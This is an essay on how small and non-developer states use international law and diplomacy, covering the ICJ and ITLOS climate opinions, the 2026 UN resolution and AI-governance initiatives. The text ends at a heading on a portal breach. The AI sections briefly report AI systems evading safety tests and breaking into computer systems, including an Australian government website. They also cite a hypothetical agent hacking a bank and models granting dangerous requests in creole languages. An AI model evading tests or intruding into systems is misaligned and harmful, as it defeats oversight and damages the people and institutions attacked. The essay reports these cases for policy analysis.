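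States agreed by consensus to ask the Court the question, but they did not all agree about the answer. New Zealand belonged to the core group, yet its delegate told the Assembly in 2026 that the resolution welcoming the opinion did not fully reflect New Zealand's position on the legal issues.

### The opinion on the law of the sea

While Vanuatu was gathering votes, other island states found a legal route that did not require a vote. On 31 October 2021, as the Glasgow climate conference opened, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed an agreement creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. Its purpose was to put a question to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court of 21 judges in Hamburg that hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

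The tribunal's rules allow it to give an advisory opinion when an international agreement related to the convention's purposes provides for one. Two governments are enough to make such an agreement, and Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda made one that included this provision. A few more island states, including Palau and Vanuatu, had joined by the time the commission filed its request in December 2022.

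The commission had to keep its question within the convention, so it asked what members must do to prevent pollution of the sea from greenhouse gases and to protect the marine environment from climate change. On 21 May 2024 the tribunal answered unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution under the convention, because they put carbon dioxide and heat into the ocean and damage it. Members must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. The tribunal called the standard of due diligence stringent and held that a country does not meet it simply by keeping its Paris Agreement commitments.

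The tribunal's opinion applies only to members of the convention, which the United States has never joined. The commission also did not ask what a state in breach would owe. Russia, a member, still maintains that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over climate questions. But the ICJ's judges cited the tribunal repeatedly the following year, including on the standard of due diligence, so the few islands that acted early had obtained a precedent for the larger case.

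### What states must do

Governments took an unusual interest in the ICJ proceedings. Delegates quoted in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an unofficial record of a later debate, said that governments and international organisations filed 91 written statements and that 96 states and 11 organisations took part in the hearings. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text of the opinion.

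The judges relied heavily on the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Some governments argued that this duty covers only direct damage across a border, such as that caused by fumes from the smelter at Trail. In paragraph 134, the judges responded by quoting the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond any country's control. They concluded that the duty also applies to the climate. The campaigners and island governments who had brought the nuclear question to the court had therefore helped Vanuatu's case.

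The duty concerns conduct, so a state does not break it merely because the climate keeps warming. According to paragraph 136, the conduct required of a government includes:

- taking appropriate measures, and precautionary ones where necessary
- following the science and relevant international standards
- assessing the risks of planned activities
- notifying and consulting other states where appropriate.

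The judges called the standard of care "stringent" (paragraph 138). They reasoned that nobody can now dispute the risk, and that states must take more care when harm is more probable and more serious. Passing a good law is not enough if officials do not enforce it. The care required also depends on a country's means and its past emissions. The judges expect most from the richest countries and least from the poorest. States such as China, whose economies have grown greatly since 1992, presumably fall somewhere in between.

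Companies and households produce most emissions, and some governments argued that states could not be responsible for them. The judges replied in paragraph 428 that a state must regulate private actors with due diligence. A power company's emissions from burning coal are not the state's act, but the government's failure to limit them can be. Under paragraph 427, a state may also commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate from emissions, including by producing fossil fuels, subsidising them or licensing exploration for them. The wrongful act is the breach of a duty of care, not the emission itself.

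The judges also gave more legal weight to the Paris Agreement than many governments had expected. Each member writes its own pledge, but the judges found in paragraph 270 that it does not have "unfettered discretion" over the contents. A pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and all the pledges together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. The judges treated 1.5 degrees as the agreed primary goal, partly because of later decisions by the treaty's members, although the 2015 text only commits members to "pursuing efforts" towards it. The 1.5-degree wording had seemed a small win for the islands in Paris, but ten years later it became part of the legal test of a pledge.

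A government cannot escape these duties by leaving the treaties, because customary law still applies to it. In paragraphs 309 to 315, the judges placed the burden on a non-member to show that its policies meet that law. This may be the most unwelcome part of the opinion for the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement.

### The large emitters' objections

Several of the largest emitters, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, wanted the judges to rely on the climate treaties and draw little from other legal rules. They were mainly concerned that those rules would introduce liability. The judges rejected the main objections, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2025) also stressed.

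| Objection | The judges' answer | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| The climate treaties displace all other rules | They neither conflict with the other rules nor show an intention to exclude them | 162–171 |
| The Paris Agreement rules out liability | Article 8 does not deal with liability, so the ordinary rules apply | 413–420 |
| Too many states contribute for one to be responsible | Scientists can measure each state's contribution, and an injured state can proceed against any state in breach | 429–431 |
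| Nobody can prove which state caused which damage | Proof is harder than with local pollution, but possible | 434–438 |

The first objection rests on *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule can take precedence over a general one. It has some force, because governments spent decades negotiating the treaties, and a state might fairly complain if judges then enforced stricter terms than it had accepted. The judges held that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or if states meant one to exclude the other. They found neither, and pointed out that governments could have written such an exclusion into the treaties.

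American negotiators had come close to excluding the ordinary rules of state responsibility with paragraph 51 of the Paris decision, but the judges read its exclusion of liability as applying only to Article 8, as the islands always had. In paragraph 419 of their opinion, the judges found support in declarations that several states had made when joining the climate treaties, affirming that the ordinary rules still applied. The islands had given up almost nothing by making these declarations, some of which were more than thirty years old.

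The court rejected some of the arguments made by the islands and their allies. In paragraph 160 the judges declined to treat "the polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted it as a general rule between themselves. They also refused to presume that a state's wrongful act had caused a claimant's damage, as some participants had proposed.

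### Causation when many states contribute

The argument from imposed risk fits climate change badly in one respect, because many states create the danger together. The judges dealt with part of this problem by separating breach from damage. In paragraph 433, they explain that a state can be responsible for breaking its duty even if no one can show harm. Causation must be proved only when a claimant wants reparation.

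The claimant must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Paragraph 437 divides this into two steps. The claimant first has to link an event or trend, such as a heatwave, to climate change, and scientific evidence will often be enough for this. It then has to show how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states, which the judges left to be decided case by case.

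Suppose a storm does $100 million of damage on an island, and scientists attribute 40 per cent of it to climate change. A country that had produced 10 per cent of all emissions might account for $4 million. If only a quarter of its emissions resulted from a breach of duty, because the rest came before the duty arose or while the government was taking proper care, its bill would fall to $1 million. The judges did not adopt this or any other formula, and they left open when each state's duties began. But by a calculation like this, a single successful claim could bring in less than its legal fees, so the island would need to sue several countries or claim for many years of damage at once.

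### Who can bring a claim, and for what

In paragraph 440 the judges described the duty to protect the climate as *erga omnes*, meaning that each state owes it to all the others. Any state, even one that has suffered no special damage, may therefore accuse another of breaching it. But under paragraph 443 only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. Other states may ask for the breach to stop, for assurances that it will not happen again, and for reparation to the injured states.

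A state found in breach could face several consequences, which paragraphs 446 to 455 describe:

- It must still perform the original duty, for example by replacing an inadequate pledge.
- It must end the breach, which may mean repealing laws or cutting emissions.
- It may have to rebuild damaged infrastructure or restore ecosystems.
- If that is impossible, it must pay compensation. Where the exact loss is uncertain, judges may exceptionally award a lump sum.
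- It may have to apologise or publicly acknowledge the wrong.

These remedies would go well beyond the voluntary loss and damage fund. But the judges did not apply them to any country or quantify anyone's losses. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report only that those harmed "may" be entitled to reparations. A claimant would still have to find a court with jurisdiction and prove both a breach and the damage it suffered.

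The opinion gave the islands more immediate help on sea-level rise. A coastal state controls fishing and seabed minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and a retreating coastline could shrink that zone. According to paragraph 362, states need not redraw their maritime boundaries once they have properly established them. In paragraph 363, the judges added that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost its land. For an atoll country that depends on selling fishing licences, a secure boundary may be worth more than an uncertain claim for damages. Large emitters could also accept secure boundaries more easily, because they required very little of them.

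*The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025) includes an essay by Wewerinke-Singh, "Harmonizing Sources, Hardening Duties". The title describes fairly well what her client, Vanuatu, had hoped for, and the judges did read several bodies of law together to support demanding duties. In their closing remarks, however, they wrote that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" in solving the problem (para. 456).

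### The resolution of May 2026

Vanuatu then returned to the UN General Assembly to turn the opinion into a programme of work. Its core group held 11 rounds of consultations over about four months. In the adopted text, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), the Assembly welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and calls on states to comply with the obligations the judges identified. It also urges them to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems and asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance.

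Vanuatu gave up a good deal to get the text adopted. An early draft reportedly proposed an international register where countries could record climate damage and the evidence for it, which would have helped anyone preparing a claim. The adopted text does not create one. On fossil fuels, the drafters used language that governments had already accepted at the 2023 Dubai climate conference. They also specified that the Secretary-General's report must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. Even the American delegate acknowledged that some of the changes had moderated the text.

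The resolution is stronger than the opinion in one respect. The judges found that a state would "not necessarily" cease to exist if it lost its territory, whereas the Assembly affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". Canada objected that this went beyond the Court's discussion.

A group of mostly oil exporters proposed four amendments on 20 May. Vanuatu moved to take them in a single vote so that opponents could not amend the text one paragraph at a time. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait called this a breach of the rules and withdrew two of the amendments in protest. The Assembly voted 92 to 56, with 19 abstentions, to combine the other two, and then rejected them. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reintroduced the withdrawn amendments from the floor, and the Assembly rejected those too.

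| Amendment | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add treaty wording on finance for developing countries, and change the paragraph on energy (one vote) | 53 | 91 | 20 |
| Delete the follow-up item from a future agenda | 33 | 100 | 23 |
| Weaken the reference to the obligations the Court identified, so that states need only take its views into account | 34 | 97 | 26 |

The finance amendment was awkward for the islands. Algeria, which introduced it, pointed out that the draft had no paragraph on the money rich countries owe under the Paris Agreement, although the judges had confirmed that this obligation is binding. Palau, speaking for AOSIS, replied that the islands shared many of the amendments' aims but would not reopen the compromise. It added that the proposed wording left out protections for small islands. Egypt voted for both the amendment and the resolution. India complained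 that the term "climate finance" did not appear in the text, and abstained on the resolution.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. About 90 governments sponsored it, compared with 132 for the 2023 request for the opinion. Governments agreed more easily to request an opinion than to welcome one that created difficulties for some of them.

### How the United States opposed the resolution

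In February 2026 American diplomats reportedly urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw its draft resolution. In the May debate the US delegate objected that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as "irrefutably authoritative", that the climate treaties were the only source of a state's climate obligations, and that no duty to prevent harm extended to the global climate as a whole. The judges had considered and rejected the last two arguments the year before. The delegate also said there was no precedent for asking the Secretary-General to report on compliance with an advisory opinion.

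One American complaint had more merit. The resolution repeats that countries have different responsibilities, but leaves out the judges' explanation that a country's responsibilities grow as it becomes richer and emits more. The EU and Canada also pointed to that part of the opinion. The omission suits China and India, which would prefer that the Assembly not repeat that they are no longer judged by their position in 1992.

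In 1954 American officials worked to keep the question of nuclear tests from reaching the Court. In 2023 the United States did not block the request for an opinion on climate change, and three years later it could not prevent the General Assembly from welcoming that opinion. Governments would probably not have worked so hard against such texts if they had thought them worthless.

### Legal effect and political effect

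The Assembly's vote of May 2026 did not make the Court's opinion binding, although some news reports claimed that it had. The Assembly can only make recommendations, and support from governments does not make an advisory opinion binding. The duties that the judges described do bind states, but they come from customary law and from treaties that governments have joined, so they already applied before the vote.

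Fiji's delegate also overstated the opinion when he told the Assembly, on behalf of the Pacific island states, that the Court had found the 1.5 degree target legally binding. A country must do its utmost towards that goal, but it does not break the law simply because the world passes 1.5 degrees. Russia understated the opinion by dismissing the figure as purely political, since the judges used it to measure whether pledges are adequate.

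The opinion is legally important because other judges may use it. A government can still argue in a later case that the ICJ misread the law, but it would have to persuade a court to disagree with fifteen unanimous judges. National judges may find the opinion especially useful, because they can give orders to their own governments without any other state's consent. In January 2026, for instance, a Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to write binding emissions targets into law and to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. That court relied mainly on European human rights law, so the order would probably have been much the same without the ICJ opinion.

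The resolution itself adds little to the law. A large vote in the Assembly can be evidence of customary law if governments vote as they do because they believe the law requires it. Several governments tried to prevent this vote from being read that way. Timor-Leste, a small island state with its own oil and gas, voted in favour but declared that its vote expressed no such belief. Australia supported the resolution without accepting every element of the opinion, and Canada maintained that customary law on climate change was not yet fully developed.

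The resolution showed that most governments support the opinion and few openly oppose it. It has not changed what the opponents do, and it helped little at the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. The proposed text there did not mention fossil fuels, although 141 governments had voted in May to urge a move away from them. The eight governments that voted against the resolution in New York were outvoted, but the climate talks work by consensus, so a group of that size can keep a sentence out of the text.

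The Assembly's follow-up will be slow. The Secretary-General's report is due during the session that opens in September 2027, and the agenda item that Kuwait tried to delete is scheduled for the following session. A lawsuit could come sooner. China, Russia and the United States do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, but Germany, Japan and the Marshall Islands do, with exceptions. The Marshall Islands could therefore in principle bring a climate case against Germany or Japan, though after its defeat in 2016 it would presumably send a diplomatic note first.

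## What non-developer states have done about AI risk

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other countries can buy these models and may suffer from their failures, but have little say in how they are made. In 2026, several of these non-developer states began to press for international safeguards. The main leaders were Norway, Finland, El Salvador, Estonia and Barbados, together with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. The Pacific governments that had led diplomacy on nuclear testing and climate change played little part.

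These states complain that others are exposing them to danger from AI and keeping its benefits to themselves. Both complaints may be justified, but the first will lead a government to want limits on AI and the second will lead it to want more of it.

| Date | Initiative | Who led | Main demand | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Declarations and votes on autonomous weapons | Austria, Costa Rica, Caribbean and West African states | A treaty of bans and limits | Risk |
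| July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The UN, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs | A say for every country | Both, but mostly access |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland | Testing, common standards, perhaps a new institution | Mostly risk |
| November 2026 | Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety | Barbados and the UN | A shared framework for managing risk | Both |

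### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

International talks on the safety of frontier AI began as invitation-only meetings. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models might cause catastrophic harm. Singapore was the only signatory that belonged to the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The following year, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives.

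In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue open to all members. Costa Rica and Spain steered the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the Dialogue lets governments and others discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue cannot make rules.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's co-chair, counted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. That cannot be literally true, since the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on AI. He probably meant that they had been absent from the main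 initiatives outside the Assembly, as his number is close to the 2024 figure of 118.

In his opening speech, Guterres came close to making the argument from imposed risk. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he described AI as an experiment on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent". He said that a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent, and that most nations had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He also said that communities near data centres carry the burden of the industry without the benefits they deserve, a complaint that Hansson's rule would support.

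Guterres accused no country by name, and he spent much of the speech on what poor countries could gain from AI. It might read a rural patient's scan in minutes or give a small farmer the same forecasts as a large agricultural company. He wanted common standards for frontier models and a global fund to bring skills, data and affordable computing power to every country. Governments could support the fund without deciding how much danger to accept.

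The co-chairs had similar priorities. Egriselda López of El Salvador spoke of governments "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In her opening remarks, published in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, she said that a seat in the room was not enough for a country without skills, infrastructure or money. Tammsaar called the risks "very real" but did not want governments to stop innovation. Neither co-chair proposed that any company delay or withhold a model.

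The UN also had trouble organising the help it already offered. On the second day, a UNESCO official reported 623 projects to build countries' AI capacity across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 projects involved more than one body. The projects had produced 508 tools and 498 pieces of research, but only 152 items in the category that included training. A small ministry could easily have trouble finding training for its staff among them.

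Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued that governments should not wait for all 193 members to agree before protecting children from AI. She said smaller coalitions could act first, as they had on climate change. Her advice suited a forum that will not meet again until 2027, in New York. Within five months, two such coalitions had made their own demands.

### The General Assembly in September

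By either of two published counts, about two-thirds of the UN's members raised AI when leaders gathered in New York that September. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it during the Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The other count is 128 delegations. The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the formal debate, in which each country gives one speech, and Gill's also covers other meetings that week.

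The number of leaders who mention AI has risen since 2017, but it is a weak measure of leadership because a leader who gives AI one sentence counts as much as one who proposes a treaty. Guterres was one of the three counted in 2017, when he praised AI's potential and warned about jobs and security in the same passage.

Devpolicy, a blog at the Australian National University, compared the speeches of the 12 Pacific island UN members and found that climate change and the oceans were still the most important issues for most of them. AI was not among the main regional themes it identified. The largest change since 2025 was in how these states spoke about great powers. Nine rejected geopolitical rivalry in their region, up from four. Five, including Vanuatu, raised the ICJ's climate opinion. Neither Vanuatu nor the Marshall Islands has brought its own AI initiative to the UN.

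This is unsurprising given what else these governments had to do in 2026. Vanuatu spent the first five months of the year getting its climate resolution through the General Assembly. The Marshall Islands had the Human Rights Council's report on nuclear testing in October, the climate conference in November and the shipping talks in December. AI may also seem remote to them, because rising seas already threaten people in Majuro and Port Vila, while the gravest dangers of AI are still mostly forecasts.

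The absence matters because these governments have the experience an AI campaign would need. Vanuatu's diplomats know how to assemble a core group, draft a question that few governments will oppose and win a contested vote. They could advise another country even if they had no time to lead a campaign themselves.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, on the sidelines of the Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The text, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long. The leaders note that AI systems have recently evaded safety tests and broken into real-world computer systems, and that leading scientists and executives fear the technology is moving faster than anyone can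 manage. They then make three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

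The demand on companies sounds firmer than it is. It is unclear who would make the tests mandatory, since the leaders address companies rather than lawmakers. They also welcome the "recently launched initiatives" on frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that in the preceding week Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct, Anthropic had announced a partnership on independent evaluation and OpenAI had released its own safety proposals.

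The proposal for an institution goes further than anything the co-chairs had asked for in Geneva. Governments could, for example, set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended bank without human help. Independent evaluators would test new models for that ability, and the institution would convene its members if a model had it. But the leaders do not say what would happen at that meeting. Nobody would have to pause the model, and the leaders do not call for a general slowdown. An agreed threshold would still be useful, because governments would know in advance what to look for and developers would find it harder to play down what their models could do.

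The signatories describe a risk but don't quite say that others are imposing it on them. They don't name the countries where companies build the models, complain that no one asked for their consent, or mention liability. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave a typical reason for signing: his country wants to use AI for its own benefit, but the risks cross borders and so require cooperation. The leaders also promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Governments that would never accuse the United States of endangering them can sign a text this mild.

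Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Most are wealthy. Singapore was again the only member of AOSIS, and no Pacific or Caribbean island state signed. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign at first.

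Some of these governments have taken part in campaigns that began with the victims of a technology. Norway hosted the first humanitarian conference on nuclear weapons, and Ireland and South Africa were in the core group for the nuclear ban. But Norway, as a NATO member, never joined the resulting treaty. It has shown that it will raise an awkward subject with its allies but may stop when going further would harm its own interests.

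By the week before the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Gill. That is about a sixth of the UN's members and a quarter of the number that endorsed Austria's pledge on nuclear weapons. A rival text, the Paris Call, may have drawn away some support. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had issued it at his own summit, and 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed it by then. Having companies' support was an advantage, although companies seldom sign promises that would burden them much.

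The European Commission may be the most important name on the Norwegian-Finnish list, because it already has power over companies that want to sell in Europe. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Macron argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets. A group that included the EU, Canada and Australia could impose such a condition without American or Chinese consent, and developers would find it expensive to lose all those customers.

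### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held in person and online on 23 November 2026. Ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel were due to take part. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. The organisers left military AI off the agenda.

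Barbados had never suffered an AI disaster, so it could not speak as a victim, as the Marshallese had about nuclear testing in 1954. Its influence came from its prime minister, Mia Mottley, who had already made the country prominent in arguments over climate finance. CBC Barbados' *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally* reports that Guterres praised the country for bringing new ideas to global debate. He had also lent it the UN's name and staff, support that few countries of its size had.

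The hosts had a good argument that poor countries are more exposed. Gill cited the World Development Report 2026, which found that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six. The same attack could therefore do far more lasting damage in a poor country than in a rich one. Guterres told the summit that the countries most exposed to AI "must have a voice" in decisions about it, rather than merely adapt to those made elsewhere, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026).

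He proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would contain:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

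Developers would also have to report serious incidents across borders. Guterres wanted national rules to be compatible, but not necessarily identical. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. A government could therefore support it without promising to restrict anyone.

Arab News quotes Guterres asking governments to develop the framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he made a much easier request at the closing press conference, asking them to "begin discussions" on it, which they can do by holding a meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments to develop the framework within a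 year.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the summit ended with a political appeal from the hosts and no firm promises of money. The newspaper found no evidence that the United States or China had made any commitments. Because the hosts did not negotiate the text, reluctant governments could not weaken it line by line, the way parts of Vanuatu's climate resolution were weakened. But the appeal did not bind governments that had not approved it, even politically.

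### Mottley on liability and a national off switch

Mottley went further than the framework in a public conversation with Guterres. When asked, she agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents, meaning an AI system that acts on its own, hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have an off switch to cut access to a company's models in an emergency. She explained that a buyer should be able to tell the seller "enough", and that this right should be a condition of sale.

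Mottley was answering hypothetical questions, not presenting a draft law, but her answers come closer to the argument from imposed risk than anything in the Norwegian-Finnish call. She identified who would create the danger, who would suffer from it and who should pay. Guterres's framework includes neither liability nor an off switch.

The two measures would deal with different dangers. An off switch would help if a Barbadian hospital or ministry were using a model that began behaving dangerously. It would do little about the hacked bank, because an agent running on a computer abroad can attack a bank in Bridgetown whether or not anyone in Barbados has bought the model. A government also couldn't switch off a model that people had already downloaded. And if banks and hospitals depended on a model, cutting it off could do serious harm.

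Liability covers the foreign attack better, in principle. The bank would have to show which company's agent had broken in and what losses it had caused, then win a judgment and collect the money. If the company had no property in Barbados, the bank would need a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment. An insurance requirement could make payment more certain, but a small country acting alone would struggle to impose one on a foreign company.

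Barbados's main problem is its size. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked its conditions could stop selling there. It also has nothing that AI developers need the way shipowners need the Marshall Islands' registry. Developers would find the conditions much harder to refuse if all 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted them together, or if the EU did.

Mottley admitted that the effort was starting late, saying "the horse has already bolted from the stables." She said only governments willing to regulate and legislate could limit the concentration of power. Barbados could begin by requiring an off switch in its own purchasing contracts, which it can do without waiting for anyone else. Other small states could then copy the wording.

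### Demands for access

Many governments that worry about AI worry at least as much about missing out on it. The organisers devoted one round table at the Bridgetown summit to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity because developing countries feared missing out. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread more quickly in the global South. Microsoft would profit from this, but many governments there agree with him.

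Guterres has asked for about $3 billion in initial pledges for his global fund to build AI capacity. In July he had said that private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars the previous year, so the fund would start with roughly what private investors spent in two days. The Bridgetown appeal named no donors, and the climate loss and damage fund is a discouraging precedent.

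The UN already helps through a network of 27 centres in five regions that share expertise on AI, up from just over 20 nominations in July. According to Berliner Zeitung, which cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, participants at Bridgetown also discussed whether countries in a region could share specialised AI chips. This is only a proposal, but it is not far-fetched, since Caribbean states already share a university and an examinations board.

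Testing in local languages would serve both safety and access. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models still work much worse, and may be less safe, in languages such as African ones and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in Haitian Creole, or give a patient worse medical advice. Local speakers are best placed to find such faults. If Caribbean governments trained testers and published their findings, they would have evidence of a danger to their own people that developers had neglected. They could collect it without having a frontier model of their own.

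A government can consistently ask for more AI and complain about the danger, just as people who want electricity may object to a badly run power station. But both requests draw on the same diplomats and goodwill, and a donor country can choose to grant only the cheaper one. If a developer's home government paid for a few training centres and a supply of chips, many recipients might find it awkward to demand limits on the models. The Marshallese had a similar difficulty when they negotiated compensation with a government that also paid much of their budget.

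### Autonomous weapons

Small states have made their firmest demands about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. In 2023, three years before the Bridgetown summit, many small states were already asking for a treaty on them. Guterres calls these weapons "killer robots" and wants international law to ban them. He repeated the call for a ban in Bridgetown, although military AI was not on the agenda.

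The campaign to regulate autonomous weapons advanced region by region. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. CARICOM members adopted a declaration in Trinidad that September, and West African states did the same in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Few of these countries could afford to develop autonomous weapons, but any of them might face an enemy that had bought some. Caribbean governments, which already struggle with smuggled guns, had reason to fear that criminals would obtain them too. These states were objecting to a risk imposed on them and weren't also asking for access to the technology, which may help explain why their demand is much clearer than those on civilian AI.

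Austria took the issue to the General Assembly, where it won large majorities.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Assembly's disarmament committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Through these resolutions the Assembly collected governments' views, held consultations in New York and urged progress towards negotiations. The main talks take place in Geneva under the convention on conventional weapons, but about a third of the UN's members, many of them small, do not belong to it. The New York meetings let these states take part in the discussions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in voting against the one in 2025.

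The Geneva talks began in 2014 and work by consensus, so a single military power can delay them. Negotiators were supposed to finish the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended the talks to 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung.

Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban did in 2016 with far fewer votes than the resolutions on autonomous weapons have received. They would face the familiar objection that the main military powers would stay away. Their position would be harder in one respect, because the nuclear ban's supporters had no nuclear weapons to give up, while some governments that voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions would have to give up weapons they want. Dozens of armies already use drones, and many are adding AI to them.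 The large majorities might shrink once negotiators defined what the treaty would forbid.

### Washington's objections

American officials have given three main reasons for opposing global governance of AI. The most familiar is economic. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, according to UN Geneva (2025). The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, although about 60 countries did.

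Officials also object to international control as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He wanted independent, sovereign nations to make the decisions. The third reason is that officials think the UN is exceeding its mandate. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel in February 2026, the American delegate called the panel an overreach. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

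The economic objection deserves the most weight. Badly designed rules could delay useful products, including those that poor countries want, and Tammsaar conceded much of this when he warned against stopping innovation. This is a reason to design rules carefully, but it does not show that developers should be free to release a model without independent tests. The complaint about competence also has some merit, since Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for AI.

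The objection to central control does not fit the actual proposals well. Guterres asked for compatible national rules, and nobody at Bridgetown proposed that the UN should license or ban a model. Mottley's off switch would even strengthen national sovereignty, because it would let each government decide whether to keep using a foreign company's product. American officials who defend national independence would struggle to explain why Barbados should not have that power.

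The United States boycotted the Human Rights Council's session on the Marshall Islands, but it has not boycotted these meetings. Its representative at the Global Dialogue, Katy Strickland, stressed the benefits of worldwide AI adoption, according to notes from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). The United States is also willing to discuss the dangers. On 20 September 2026, the day before the Norwegian-Finnish call, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety.

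China's absence from the call needs a different explanation, because China voted for the scientific panel and regularly supports a central role for the UN. It has proposed its own world AI organisation, based in Shanghai, and may prefer an institution it can help design. The two countries with the most influence over frontier AI are willing to discuss its risks with each other, but those talks do not include the governments that met in Bridgetown.

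## Whether the argument from imposed risk carries over to AI

The governments that met in Bridgetown would have a stronger claim to join the American and Chinese talks if they could make the same complaint about AI that the Marshallese made about fallout. A good test case is from June 2026, when an American company's AI system broke into an Australian government website. Australia is neither small nor poor, but it is a non-developer state.

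### The Medicare portal breach

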